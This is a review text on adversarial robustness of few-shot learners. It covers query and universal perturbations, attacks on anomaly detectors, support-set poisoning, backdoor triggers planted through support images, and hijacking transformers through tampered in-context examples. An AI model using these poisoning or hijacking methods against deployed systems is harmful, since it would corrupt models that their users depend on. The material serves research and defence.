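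Attacks computed on a different encoder become much more effective with a larger budget and a better optimiser. Pulfer and colleagues raised the root-mean-square change to about 6.4 brightness levels and computed the attack on an encoder called iBOT. With plain PGD, DINOv2 still classified 85.5% of the images correctly, against 90.5% without an attack. With SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 39.2%, and that of two other encoders, MSN and MAE, fell to 17.9% and 13.5%. Not knowing the encoder therefore hinders an attacker but doesn't reliably prevent the attack.

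Adapting a public encoder might also protect it, if the adapted version differs enough from the one the attacker can download. Pulfer and colleagues adapted three encoders in two ways. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. The team then attacked the adapted models with perturbations computed on the public versions.

| Encoder | Not adapted | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
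|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

*Accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, under a label-free attack on the public encoder.*

A few-shot learner built on a foundation model usually leaves the encoder frozen, so it is as vulnerable as the first column shows, or nearly so. In the last column, the attack failed because its surrogate no longer matched the fully fine-tuned target. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could compute a new attack, so this result doesn't show that full fine-tuning makes a model robust.

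### One perturbation for every query

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. Hu, Zou and colleagues, in *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), consider an attacker who has downloaded a pretrained encoder but doesn't have its training images or know what tasks others will use it for. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a perturbation, on a substitute set of images called the proxy dataset. The perturbation can change each colour value by at most 10/255.

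Hu and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of queries on which the perturbation fools the classifier. They first tested GAP, a generator-based method from 2018 that had averaged 89.4% on three ordinary image classifiers. Against a few-shot learner with an encoder trained on mini-ImageNet, GAP reached 47.7% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 40.9% on 5-shot tasks. Against ANIL, a variant of MAML, it reached 66.5% and 64.2%. GAP couldn't attack prototypical networks because it needs a fixed classifier, and their prototype head changes with every task.

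Hu and colleagues trace the weakness to two differences between the conditions the attacker is trained under and the task it later attacks. They call the first task shift. The generator is trained to fool a classifier with 64 classes and plenty of training data, but is then used against one that may have only five classes and one example of each. To isolate this effect, they built test tasks from new images of the encoder's own training classes and varied only the number of classes, from 5 to 64, and the number of shots, from 1 to 20. The attack became less successful as the tasks differed more from the original 64-class task.

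The other difference is semantic shift, a change in what the images show. Hu and colleagues tested this by varying the datasets while keeping the shape of the task constant. The attacks succeeded less often as either the test images or the proxy images became less similar to mini-ImageNet.

Some of the apparent task shift may only reflect the number of classes. Random answers are wrong 98% of the time with 64 classes but 80% of the time with five, so a perturbation that just scrambled the predictions would also appear to weaken as the number of classes fell. The same applies to the comparison with ordinary classifiers, which had far more than five classes. Hu and colleagues next changed how the generator trains while keeping the test tasks the same, which gives better evidence. The target was a ResNet-12 encoder trained on mini-ImageNet, and the proxy images came from CIFAR-FS unless the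 table lists another source.

| How the generator trains | 1-shot success | 5-shot success |
|---|---|---|
| Against the encoder's original 64-way classifier | 65.07% | 61.73% |
| On proxy tasks, with a new linear classifier for each | 70.87% | 68.87% |
| The same, but with the encoder's own training images | 76.75% | 74.67% |
| On proxy tasks, with prototypes | 80.04% | 77.69% |
| With prototypes and a logarithmic loss | 80.72% | 78.35% |
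| With prototypes, a logarithmic loss and smoothed labels | 81.56% | 79.00% |

A proxy task imitates the few-shot tasks that the attacker expects. The attacker draws five classes and one example of each from the proxy dataset, fits a small classifier to these examples, and trains the generator to fool that classifier on other images of the same classes. This alone added nearly six points to attack success in the 1-shot case. Success changed little when the proxy tasks had a moderately different number of classes or shots than the tasks under attack.

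The third row is an idealised test, because this attacker doesn't have the encoder's training images. Its higher success shows that the choice of images mattered. Hu and colleagues then found that prototypes could do even better with only the proxy images. Their explanation is that an encoder tends to place the embeddings of unfamiliar images near those of its own training data. This helps the attacker, but fitting a linear classifier to the proxy labels partly undoes the effect. A prototype is only an average, so it uses those labels only to group the images. The final 1.5 points came from the new loss and the smoothed labels, which give the correct class a probability below 100%.

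Results on other learners only partly support the claim that prototypes remove the dependence on the proxy images. For the learner in the table, replacing CIFAR-FS with the encoder's own training images barely changed the final result, from 81.56% to 81.63%. For R2-D2 with the same type of encoder, the same replacement raised success from 70.3% to 77.2%. With CIFAR-FS as the proxy, the full method reached 69.0% on a prototypical network with a ResNet-12 encoder and 60.0% on one with a ResNet-18.

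The advantage over earlier label-free methods also varies. AdvEncoder, introduced by Zhou and colleagues in 2023, creates "downstream-agnostic adversarial examples" by training a generator to separate the embeddings of altered images from those of the originals, without proxy tasks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, AdvEncoder fooled one learner 76.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for their own method. On 5-shot tasks with a prototypical network trained on mini-ImageNet, the rates were nearly the same, at 67.8% for AdvEncoder and 68.0% for their method. When the network was trained on the larger Tiered-ImageNet, the rates were 60.4% and 78.3%. Hu and colleagues also tried replacing their loss with one that lowers the cosine similarity between original and altered embeddings, much like the label-free attack on a single image. This version reached 79.3%, so the attack kept most of its effect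 without proxy tasks.

The best universal perturbations raised error rates to nearly 80% on 5-way tasks, roughly the level of guessing. PGD on individual queries did far more damage, leaving almost no correct answers. Hu and colleagues don't make clear whether their measure includes queries that the learner would have misclassified without the attack, and these can be a large share in 1-shot tasks.

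A simple calculation shows how one pattern could bring a learner to this level. Suppose the perturbation moves every query embedding z by the same vector v. The squared distance to the prototype cₖ becomes

‖z + v − cₖ‖² = ‖z + v‖² − 2z·cₖ − 2v·cₖ + ‖cₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so v affects the comparison only through v·cₖ. If v is long enough, that term outweighs the rest, and the learner assigns every query to the prototype that lies farthest in the direction of v. With equally many queries from five classes, it gets four of the five classes wrong, an error rate of 80%. Hu and colleagues don't report whether their perturbations work this way. A real encoder would not move every image by the same amount, but the calculation shows why the attacker doesn't need to know which classes the task will contain.

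Sharing an encoder also carries a risk. A new support set changes the prototypes, but one of them still lies farthest along v. Few-shot learners built on the same public encoder can therefore share the same weakness, and a single perturbation may work against all of them. Hu and colleagues found this for tasks whose classes were new to both the encoder and the attacker. But they computed each perturbation on the encoder they attacked, so their success rates don't apply to an encoder that the attacker cannot obtain.

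### Few-shot anomaly detection

Factories use anomaly detectors to find defective parts. A few-shot detector receives between one and eight photographs of normal parts and must flag anything that differs. Khan and Krawczyk (2025, revised 2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attack a detector of this kind built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The detector works as follows:

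1. Pass the normal photographs through the encoder and store all their patch embeddings in a memory bank.
2. Pass the test image through the same encoder, which produces an embedding for each of 1,024 patches.
3. Score each patch by its cosine distance to the nearest embedding in the bank.
4. Average the highest 1% of the patch scores, about ten patches, to get a score for the whole image.

PGD has trouble with the third step because the score depends on whichever stored embedding is nearest. As the image changes, a different embedding can become the nearest, and the gradient then changes abruptly. According to Khan and Krawczyk, the resulting signal is too noisy to guide a standard attack.

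They solve this by training a small neural network, the DistanceProbe, to predict the nearest-neighbour distance from a patch embedding. Its training data come from 50 normal images outside the support set. The network is smooth enough for gradients to pass through it and the encoder back to the pixels. On held-out patches, the rank correlation between its predictions and the true distances was above 0.85 in every product category. The DistanceProbe is a surrogate only for the detector's scoring rule, since the attacker uses the real encoder.

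The attacker also knows which images are defective and where the defects are. PGD raises the predicted distances in normal regions and lowers them in defective ones, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. Khan and Krawczyk measure the effect with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores would give 50%. On VisA, a benchmark of 12 product categories, the attack lowered the one-shot detector's AUROC from 85.7% to 21.2%.

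The score is below chance because the attack reverses the ranking rather than scrambling it. Normal parts now look unusual, and defective parts look like those in the memory bank. The attacker needs labels to do this reliably, because the two kinds of image have to be pushed in opposite directions. Someone trying to get a faulty part past inspection would probably alter only the images of faulty parts, so the two-sided attack is better understood as a severe test of the detector than as a likely threat.

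Khan and Krawczyk's defence leaves the encoder frozen and uses only the normal support images. Its first part, PatchShift, processes the test image and seven copies shifted by up to seven pixels in each direction. The encoder divides an image into a grid of 14-pixel patches, and a perturbation designed for one alignment with this grid works less well when the image shifts. PatchShift takes the median of the eight scores at each location, which limits the influence of a few badly affected versions.

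The second part, FeaturePurifier, is a small network meant to undo the damage to the embeddings. It trains on pairs of embeddings from the support images, one clean and one disturbed by random noise or an attack. It learns to map the disturbed embedding to the clean one and to leave clean embeddings unchanged.

The table gives the resulting AUROC on VisA and on two other industrial benchmarks, MVTec-AD and MPDD.

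| Dataset and shots | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD, 1-shot | 96.5% | 20.8% | 65.1% |
| MVTec-AD, 8-shot | 98.0% | 23.5% | 82.6% |
| VisA, 1-shot | 85.7% | 21.2% | 51.6% |
| VisA, 8-shot | 92.5% | 24.4% | 62.0% |
| MPDD, 1-shot | 74.8% | 30.1% | 52.1% |
| MPDD, 8-shot | 81.9% | 34.1% | 60.8% |

The defence lowered AUROC on unaltered images only slightly, by at most about 3.5 points in any setting. The rise from 21.2% to 51.6% under attack makes it look much more successful than it was. With one shot on VisA or MPDD, the defended detector ranked attacked images hardly better than chance. Performance recovered to a level that might be useful only on MVTec-AD with several normal examples. More shots helped because FeaturePurifier had more images to learn from.

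The defence was better at locating defects. Khan and Krawczyk measure how well the detector covers each defective region. In the one-shot setting on VisA, the attack lowered this score from 90.7% to 17.2%, and the defence raised it to 67.2%. With four shots on MVTec-AD, FeaturePurifier alone gave a slightly better image-level AUROC than the two parts of the defence combined (78.4% against 76.2%), but adding PatchShift raised the localisation score from 52.8% to 64.4%.

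The defended detector did worse with larger encoders. In the same four-shot setting, its AUROC was 76.2% with the smallest DINOv2, 68.0% with the next size up and 69.8% with an even larger one. Khan and Krawczyk think the deeper networks amplify small input changes more.

The attacker in all these results ignores the defence, so Khan and Krawczyk also tested an adaptive attack, which computes gradients through FeaturePurifier and averages them over random shifts. With four shots, the adaptive attack reduced AUROC to 67.1% on MVTec-AD, compared with 76.2% under the ordinary attack, and to 55.4% on MPDD, compared with 59.4%. On VisA it was slightly weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving AUROC at 62.5% instead of 61.8%. An attacker who knows more should be able to do at least as much damage, so these were probably not the worst possible perturbations. Khan and Krawczyk say that the test rules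 out gradient obfuscation, in which a defence only appears to work because it hides useful gradients from the attacker. That conclusion is too strong given the VisA result, and a better adaptive attack could lower the defended scores further.

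## Attacks on the support set

An attack on the support set corrupts the classifier before the first query. The learner processes its labelled examples once and uses the result for every later query, so a few altered examples can cause wrong predictions on images the attacker never saw.

Attackers may well get the chance to tamper with a support set. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, point out that people use few-shot learning because trusted examples are scarce, and may then accept images from sources they can't vouch for. Agarwal and colleagues found by searching that even unaltered, correctly labelled examples can ruin a learner's accuracy. An attacker can skip the search and make a harmful set with small pixel changes to the images already there.

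### The bilevel problem

In a support attack, the attacker changes the labelled images to maximise the learner's query loss after it adapts to them. This is a bilevel problem because the learner's adaptation is nested inside the attacker's optimisation. Each time the attacker changes the images, the learner has to adapt again before the attacker can measure the query loss, and the PGD gradient has to pass back through that adaptation to reach the pixels.

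For a prototypical network, the gradient through the adaptation step is short enough to write out. Take one query with embedding z and true class y. The slopes of its loss with respect to the prototypes are

∂L/∂c_y = 2(1 − p(y))(c_y − z)

∂L/∂cₖ = 2p(k)(z − cₖ) for every other class k

An attacker who follows these slopes pushes the correct prototype away from the query and pulls the others towards it. In a K-shot task, shifting one support embedding moves its prototype by only 1/K of that shift.

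With many queries, the pushes and pulls partly cancel. Suppose the prototypes c₁ and c₂ are at (0,0) and (4,0), with a query of the first class at (1,0) and one of the second class at (3,0). By symmetry, the learner gives both queries the same small probability w of belonging to the wrong class. The first query pushes c₁ to the left with strength 2w, while the second pulls it to the right with strength 6w. So c₁ moves towards the second class and, by symmetry, c₂ moves towards the first. If the budget allows the prototypes to change places, the learner gets both queries wrong. A support attack can therefore push accuracy below chance, which merely scrambling the prototypes wouldn't do.

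The calculation takes more computation for MAML, because the support images influence each of its gradient steps. Differentiating through each step requires second derivatives, and the attacker has to add up the contributions from all the steps.

### MetaAttacker

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) carried out an early attack of this kind, called MetaAttacker, in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*. Their attacker knows the learner's weights and adaptation procedure but has no access to the queries. MetaAttacker therefore replaces the query loss with the adapted learner's loss on the unaltered support images, in the hope that a classifier that fails on these will also fail on new images of the same classes. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021), which describes this setting, found little other work on poisoned support sets.

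Xu and colleagues also limited how many images the attacker could alter, since a victim is less likely to notice one odd image than ten. Trying every choice of 10 images out of 25 would take about 3.3 million attacks. MetaAttacker builds up its choice greedily instead:

1. Run the full attack on each of the 25 images alone, and keep the image that raises the loss most.
2. Pair that image with each of the other 24 in turn, attack both images together, and keep the best pair.
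3. Continue adding one image at a time until the limit is reached.

Choosing ten images greedily takes 205 attacks and may miss a better combination. Each attack consists of 100 PGD steps, and the learner adapts again at every step.

Xu and colleagues tested MAML on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks with a budget of 8/255. They kept only tasks on which MAML normally exceeded 55% accuracy, reasoning that it was pointless to attack a learner that had already failed. The table gives accuracy on unaltered queries after MAML takes 1, 5 or 10 gradient steps on the altered support set.

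| Support images altered | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 of 25 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 of 25 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 of 25 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 of 25 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| 10 of 25, random noise | 62.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| None, but random starting weights | 23.4% | 23.4% | 27.5% |

Altering a single image lowered the one-step learner's score by 15 points. With ten altered images, every version of MAML did worse than a randomly initialized network adapted to clean examples, so the attack more than cancelled the benefit of meta-training. Random noise within the same budget had almost no effect.

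Taking more adaptation steps seemed to help, and Xu and colleagues describe this as a gain in robustness. The attack may instead have been weaker because a longer chain of derivatives is harder to optimise, in which case a better attack would narrow the gap. On Omniglot the number of steps made little difference. With ten altered drawings, accuracy fell from about 99% to between 61% and 64%, whether MAML took one step or ten. The attack also needed much larger pixel changes there, up to 30% of the brightness range, and altering one drawing lowered accuracy by less than three points.

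Xu and colleagues then attacked one class at a time. In a direct attack, the attacker alters examples of the target class, the one the learner is meant to misrecognise. In what they call an influence attack, the attacker alters only examples of another class, for instance changing pictures of dogs so that the learner no longer recognises cats. Direct attacks on all five examples reduced MAML's accuracy on the target class to around 10%. Influence attacks also worked, most clearly when MAML took a single step, because every support image helps determine the shared weights.

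*Probing Few-Shot Learners by Attacking Their Embeddings* repeated these tests on Omniglot with prototypical networks and SNAIL, a model that reads the labelled examples as a sequence and uses attention to label the query at the end. Accuracy dropped sharply for both as the number of altered examples grew. Both kinds of single-class attack worked on SNAIL, but influence attacks had hardly any effect on prototypical networks.

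The likely reason is geometric. Altering the dogs moves only the dog prototype and leaves the cat prototype in the middle of the cats. If the cat queries lie symmetrically around their prototype, the flat boundary between the two prototypes leaves at least half of them on the cat side, wherever the dog prototype moves. A direct attack has no such limit because it moves the cat prototype, so the cat queries can end up closer to the prototype of any of the other four classes.

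### Adversarial support poisoning

*Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, a 2021 workshop paper by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, introduced a second attack and showed that it could make predictions worse than chance. The same team tested it much more thoroughly in 2022. They describe it as the first poisoning attack on trained few-shot classifiers, although MetaAttacker is older. The main difference is that the attacker here has enough labelled images to form a seed query set and can attack the query loss itself.

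The algorithm runs PGD on all the altered support images at once to raise the loss on the seed queries, and the learner adapts again at every step. Oldewage and colleagues call the result a colluding set because the images can combine their effects on the classifier, so no single image needs to do much harm.

*Probing Few-Shot Learners by Attacking Their Embeddings* compares this joint optimisation with a simpler method, the swap attack, to see what the joint optimisation adds. In the swap attack, the learner first adapts to the clean support set, and the attacker runs an ordinary query attack on other images of the same classes. The attacker then puts these altered images, with their correct labels, into the support set. The swap attack takes less computation because its gradients never pass through the adaptation step. It works for much the same reason that mislabelled examples do, since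 each image's embedding resembles a class other than the one on its label.

Oldewage and colleagues attacked Simple CNAPS by altering 20% of the examples in every class. By their conversion, the budget was 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels out of 255. They tested each support set on up to 50 sets of queries that the attack had not used. The table covers seven of the ten datasets for which they give figures.

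| Dataset | Unaltered | Joint attack, seed queries | Joint attack, new queries | Swap attack, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Quick Draw | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| MNIST | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

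On Aircraft, a joint attack on a fifth of the examples reduced accuracy on new queries from 78.5% to 7.2%, while the swap attack reduced it to 65.3%. The joint attack somewhat overfits its seed queries, but most of the damage carries over to new ones. The attacks were less effective on Quick Draw's sketches and MNIST's handwritten digits, as they were on Omniglot in other tests.

A prototype that moves only a fifth as far as one of its examples should be fairly hard to displace. In Simple CNAPS, however, the support set also determines the scales and shifts inside the encoder, so altering a few examples can change how the network embeds the unaltered examples and the queries. Oldewage and colleagues say that attacks on MAML, CNAPS and ordinary prototypical networks had similar outcomes, but they give figures only for Simple CNAPS, so their results don't show how much these changes in embedding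 contribute to the attack's success.

### Why the joint attack transfers poorly

All these attackers had the learner's weights. Oldewage and colleagues expected the joint attack to keep its advantage against other models because it exploits the learning procedure, which the surrogate and target would share. They computed attacks on Simple CNAPS with a ResNet-18 encoder (encoder A) and tried them on two targets. One target used encoder A with its task-specific scales and shifts turned off. The other used encoder B, a ResNet-18 trained on the same data under similar conditions, also without these adjustments. All three models used the same head.

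| Model | Unaltered | Whole set, joint | Whole set, swap | Half the set, joint | Half the set, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: A, adaptive | 54% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Target: A, not adaptive | 50% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Target: B, not adaptive | 39–40% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

*Accuracy on CIFAR-100 after attacks on the whole support set or half of it.*

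The attacks transferred well when the attacker altered every support image. When half the images remained clean, both attacks were much less effective, and the joint attack did no better than the one that needs less compute. Even this setting favored the attacker, because the perturbation budget was 30% of the brightness range. Oldewage and colleagues consider changes of that size mostly imperceptible, but the budget is almost ten times the usual 8/255.

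On ImageNet, the swap attack was clearly better. With a budget of 10% of the range, it lowered encoder B's accuracy from 45.7% to 35.7%, while the joint attack lowered it to 41.8%. Yet the same swap attack lowered accuracy only from 54.1% to 50.9% on the surrogate, the model that produced it. Oldewage and colleagues do not explain this result, but it shows that an attack's strength on the surrogate can be a poor guide to its strength on other models.

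*Probing Few-Shot Learners by Attacking Their Embeddings* considers two possible reasons for the poor transfer. The surrogate and target might have different boundaries between classes, or the attack might overfit the details of the surrogate and the particular support set. The paper tries a remedy for each.

To match the surrogate's decision boundaries to the target's, the researchers labelled the surrogate's support set with the target's predictions instead of the true labels. This helped both attacks considerably, so mismatched boundaries account for part of their loss in effectiveness. An attacker would need to query the target to obtain these labels.

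"Probing Few-Shot Learners by Attacking Their Embeddings" describes three attempts to reduce overfitting. The first swapped the clean support images for others during the attack, so that the altered images couldn't rely on particular clean ones. The second used dropout, randomly switching off some of the encoder's task-specific adjustments. The third, a "hot start", spent half the steps on an ordinary query attack and the other half on the joint attack, in case the query attack led to a more transferable solution. The table gives results for the first two attempts and for the relabelled support set.

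| Change to the attack | Unaltered | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Label the support set with the target's predictions | 43.9% | 19.2% | 21.4% |
| Exchange the clean images during the attack | 41.3% | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Drop out individual adjustment layers | 38.3% | 26.5% | 30.5% |

*Accuracy of encoder B on CIFAR-100 with half the support set altered.*

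Exchanging the clean images didn't help the attacker. In a second version, the attacker altered only 20% of the images and exchanged more of the clean ones. This attack did worse, lowering accuracy only from 55.1% to 51.7%, but because it changed two things at once, it gives little evidence about the effect of the exchange itself. The hot start, tested on ImageNet, transferred no better than the joint attack alone and sometimes worse. Dropout helped slightly.

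Oldewage and colleagues conclude that none of these changes gave the joint attack a significant advantage over the swap attack, but their figures are a little less clear. In the relabelled and dropout rows, the joint attack led by 2.2 and 4.0 points, and the reported 95% intervals don't overlap. On ImageNet, however, the swap attack led by 3 to 6 points in every transfer test. Neither attack was consistently better, which is still surprising given how far ahead the joint attack was with full access to the model.

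The experiments do not establish the cause. A plausible explanation is that a colluding set depends on many small embedding shifts adding up in one direction. With another encoder, those shifts point in different directions and partly cancel, so the clean half of the support set keeps the prototypes from moving much. A swap image can do some harm by itself if its embedding is still out of place in the new encoder.

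### Feature collisions and backdoors

An attacker may prefer a learner that works normally and fails only when the attacker wants it to. Users notice a classifier that gets everything wrong. *FCert* (2024) describes a method for targeting a single query, the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The attacker picks a test image x and a support image s that carries the label the attacker wants x to receive, then solves

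minimise ‖f(s + δ) − f(x)‖ + λ‖δ‖ over δ

The altered support image still looks like its own class and keeps its correct label, but its embedding is nearly the same as that of x. A classifier that fits these embeddings will probably give x that image's label.

Averaging can weaken this attack. In a one-shot task, the attack moves the wrong prototype almost exactly onto the query. But a five-shot task might have the query at (1,0), its own prototype at (0,0) and all five examples of the other class at (4,0). Moving one of those five onto the query shifts their prototype only to (3.4,0), which is still farther from the query than the correct prototype. A nearest-neighbour classifier would switch to the wrong class because the moved example is now the closest to the query.

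In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen label to any later image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, and to classify other images normally. Liu and colleagues measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered queries that receive the chosen label, along with accuracy on clean queries. They assume the attacker can alter the support set but not the encoder.

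Six standard attacks were first tested on Baseline++, a learner that trains a new last layer on the support set. On 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, none achieved a high success rate while preserving accuracy on clean queries. BadNets, the best-known, made the learner give the chosen label on 36.2% of triggered queries, compared with 19.2% for an unattacked learner, and lowered clean accuracy from 71.4% to 64.4%. Refool, which disguises its trigger as a reflection, succeeded 69.8% of the time, but clean accuracy was still only 65.3%. On prototypical networks, none of the standard attacks that could be applied did noticeably better than chance.

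Liu and colleagues attribute this to the distances between embeddings. A small patch or faint pattern barely moves an image's embedding, so triggered and clean images lie close together. With thousands of examples, a learner can still separate them, but with 25 it tends to fit one group at the expense of the other. If few examples carry the trigger, the learner doesn't learn to respond to it, and if many do, it fails to learn the real classes. The support set is also small enough to inspect by eye. Mislabelling just one image per class makes 20% of the labels wrong, and a patch that keeps reappearing is easy to spot.

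Their evidence for the overlap is partly a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and doesn't reliably preserve distances. A better test is to change the distance between triggered and clean embeddings and see whether the backdoor works. Liu and colleagues did this by optimising a trigger to move embeddings as far as possible from their clean positions. They kept the trigger out of the support set and slightly perturbed correctly labelled support examples to arrange their embeddings around it.

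| Learner | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, with backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 71.4% | 65.5% | 89.1% |
| MAML | 65.2% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Prototypical network | 69.9% | 61.6% | 60.1% |

The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time with a single example per class. Further training on the original, clean support images for ten epochs left the success rate above 80%. So a few-shot learner can acquire a lasting association from very few examples, provided the encoder places the relevant images far from everything else. How many examples this takes depends on both the head and how the encoder arranges the data.

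"Memorise" may be too strong a word here. Altering only the target class's examples gave a success rate of 54.0%, while altering only the other classes, which left the target class's images clean, gave 73.8%. The earlier calculation for universal perturbations may explain this. If a trigger shifts every embedding by a long vector v, the learner chooses the class whose prototype lies farthest along v. The attacker only has to put the target class in that position, and can do so by moving its prototype forward or the others back. The prototypical network was still vulnerable, although it has no trainable layer in which to store a trigger.

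Stronger encoders gave less protection. On four CLIP encoders, the attack succeeded between 81.8% and 99.9% of the time, with clean accuracy between 86.6% and 95.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's classes form such distinct groups that a trigger can move well away from all of them. In each case, the attacker had access to the victim's encoder. Attacks using support sets prepared on a different encoder succeeded only about 20% of the time, which is chance for five classes. Combining perturbations from several encoders raised this to over 40%.

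### Prompt examples as a support set

A transformer can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. These examples serve as a support set, and an attacker can tamper with them in much the same way. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald et al., 2024) studies such attacks in a setting simple enough for exact analysis. Each task has a hidden weight vector w of 20 random numbers. The prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ (40 pairs in training), followed by a query x_q, and the transformer has to predict w·x_q.

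The attacker replaces one or more pairs to force a particular wrong answer, y_bad. Anwar and colleagues call this hijacking. It is a stricter goal than raising the loss, because the output has to match a chosen number.

For a single-layer linear transformer, a simplified model without the usual softmax in its attention, they prove that one pair is always enough. Earlier work had shown that such a model, once trained, carries out a form of gradient descent on the prompt. In the plainest version, one step of size η from zero weights, the prediction is

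ŷ = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

Every example adds a term of its own, and nothing limits how large a term can be. Changing the label of example j by

(y_bad − ŷ) / (η xⱼ·x_q)

produces exactly the answer the attacker wants, unless xⱼ and x_q are perpendicular, which has probability zero for random vectors. The attacker can also choose any nonzero label and find an input xⱼ to go with it. The theorem holds at every stage of training, so more training doesn't remove the weakness.

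Unlike attacks on images, these attacks don't limit the size of the change. With 40 examples and η = 1/40, shifting the prediction by a typical amount, about 4.5, requires changing one label by about 40. That is roughly nine times the size of an ordinary label, and a person checking the prompt would notice it. Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that the learned procedure, like ordinary least squares (the standard method of fitting a line), can't identify and discard outliers.

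Larger transformers built like the language model GPT-2 have no such formula, but gradient-based attacks hijacked them too. Anwar and colleagues then tested whether prompts that hijacked one model also hijacked others. Attacks transferred readily between small transformers but poorly between larger ones that shared an architecture and training recipe and differed only in their random seed, even though these larger models did about equally well on ordinary prompts. Attacks on the linear transformer also failed against the GPT-2-style models, and attacks transferred poorly between transformers and least squares.

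Researchers had previously argued that GPT-2-style transformers learn to perform least squares on their prompts. If they did so exactly, a prompt that hijacked least squares would hijack them too. The poor transfer is therefore evidence against that claim, at least for prompts unlike those in training. Anwar and colleagues also suggest that the differences between seeds may mean the larger models learned different algorithms for the same task.

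Poor transfer of an attack shows that two models respond differently to unusual examples, but not whether their procedures or their representations are responsible. In experiments by Oldewage and colleagues, attacks became much less effective when transferred between two learners with the same prototype rule, because the encoders represented the images differently. Two transformers could likewise follow the same procedure on different internal representations of the prompt.

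## Perturbing features inside the network

A direct feature perturbation skips the pixels and changes the activations at one layer. Let h be those activations for an image with label y, and let g be the rest of the network. The researcher solves

maximise L(g(h + δ), y) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

This takes less computation than PGD on the image because the gradient doesn't pass through the layers before h. At the embedding of a prototypical network, it takes no search, since the margin formula gives the distance and the direction. *The Devil is in Low-Level Features for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Segmentation* (2025) ran this kind of test layer by layer on models that outline objects in unfamiliar kinds of image, and found that the loss rose much more sharply when the perturbation entered at the early layers.

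### Which features can an image produce?

The drawback is that there may be no image that produces the altered activations. For an encoder f, an image x and a pixel budget ε, the embeddings within an attacker's reach form the set

R = {f(x + δ) : no colour value changes by more than ε}

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) defines this set for a network's final layer and calls it the adversarial polytope. A feature probe instead searches the ball of radius r around f(x).

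In a simple example, an image has only two colour values, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder outputs two features, 10(x₁ + x₂) and x₁ − x₂. The budget allows each colour value to change by at most 0.1. Raising both values by 0.1 increases the first feature by 2 and does not change the second. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the second feature by 0.2 and does not change the first. The reachable set is therefore a thin diamond around the original embedding, with corners 2 away along the first axis and 0.2 away along the second. A feature probe of radius 1 searches a disc, and about 81% of that disc lies outside the diamond.

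The probe can report false vulnerabilities and miss real ones. If a class boundary lies 0.5 away along the second axis, the probe crosses it, but no image within the budget can. If the boundary lies 1.5 away along the first axis, the probe does not reach it, but an attacker can cross it by brightening both pixels.

A disc of radius 0.199 fits inside the diamond, so an image within the budget can cause any failure the probe finds there. A disc of radius 2 covers the whole diamond, so a classifier that withstands every feature change up to 2 also withstands every allowed image change. Between 0.199 and 2, the probe's result doesn't show what a pixel attack could do, whether the probe succeeds or fails.

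With real encoders, the lower radius can be zero. R2-D2's embeddings on mini-ImageNet have 72,576 numbers, but each image has only 21,168, so the embeddings of all possible images form an extremely thin surface in feature space. No ball fits inside this surface, and a randomly perturbed embedding almost certainly falls outside it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a comparable result for language models, that almost surely no prompt can produce activations that have been altered directly.

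A perturbed embedding that no image produces may still lie very close to one that an image does produce, and the two may be on the same side of a class boundary. The way to find out is to look for the image. If v is the feature change that fooled the head, the researcher can run PGD on the pixels to minimise

‖f(x + δ) − (f(x) + v)‖

and check whether the prediction changes. Success proves that the weakness is real, though failure may only mean that the search was too weak.

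*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that adversarially trained image classifiers resisted attacks on their input but remained highly vulnerable to attacks on their hidden layers. Adversarial training may have shrunk the set of features that an attacker can reach through the input but not moved the decision boundaries farther away. If so, many of the hidden-layer failures could never occur in use. But some probably could, because further training against hidden-layer attacks also improved the networks' accuracy under input attacks.

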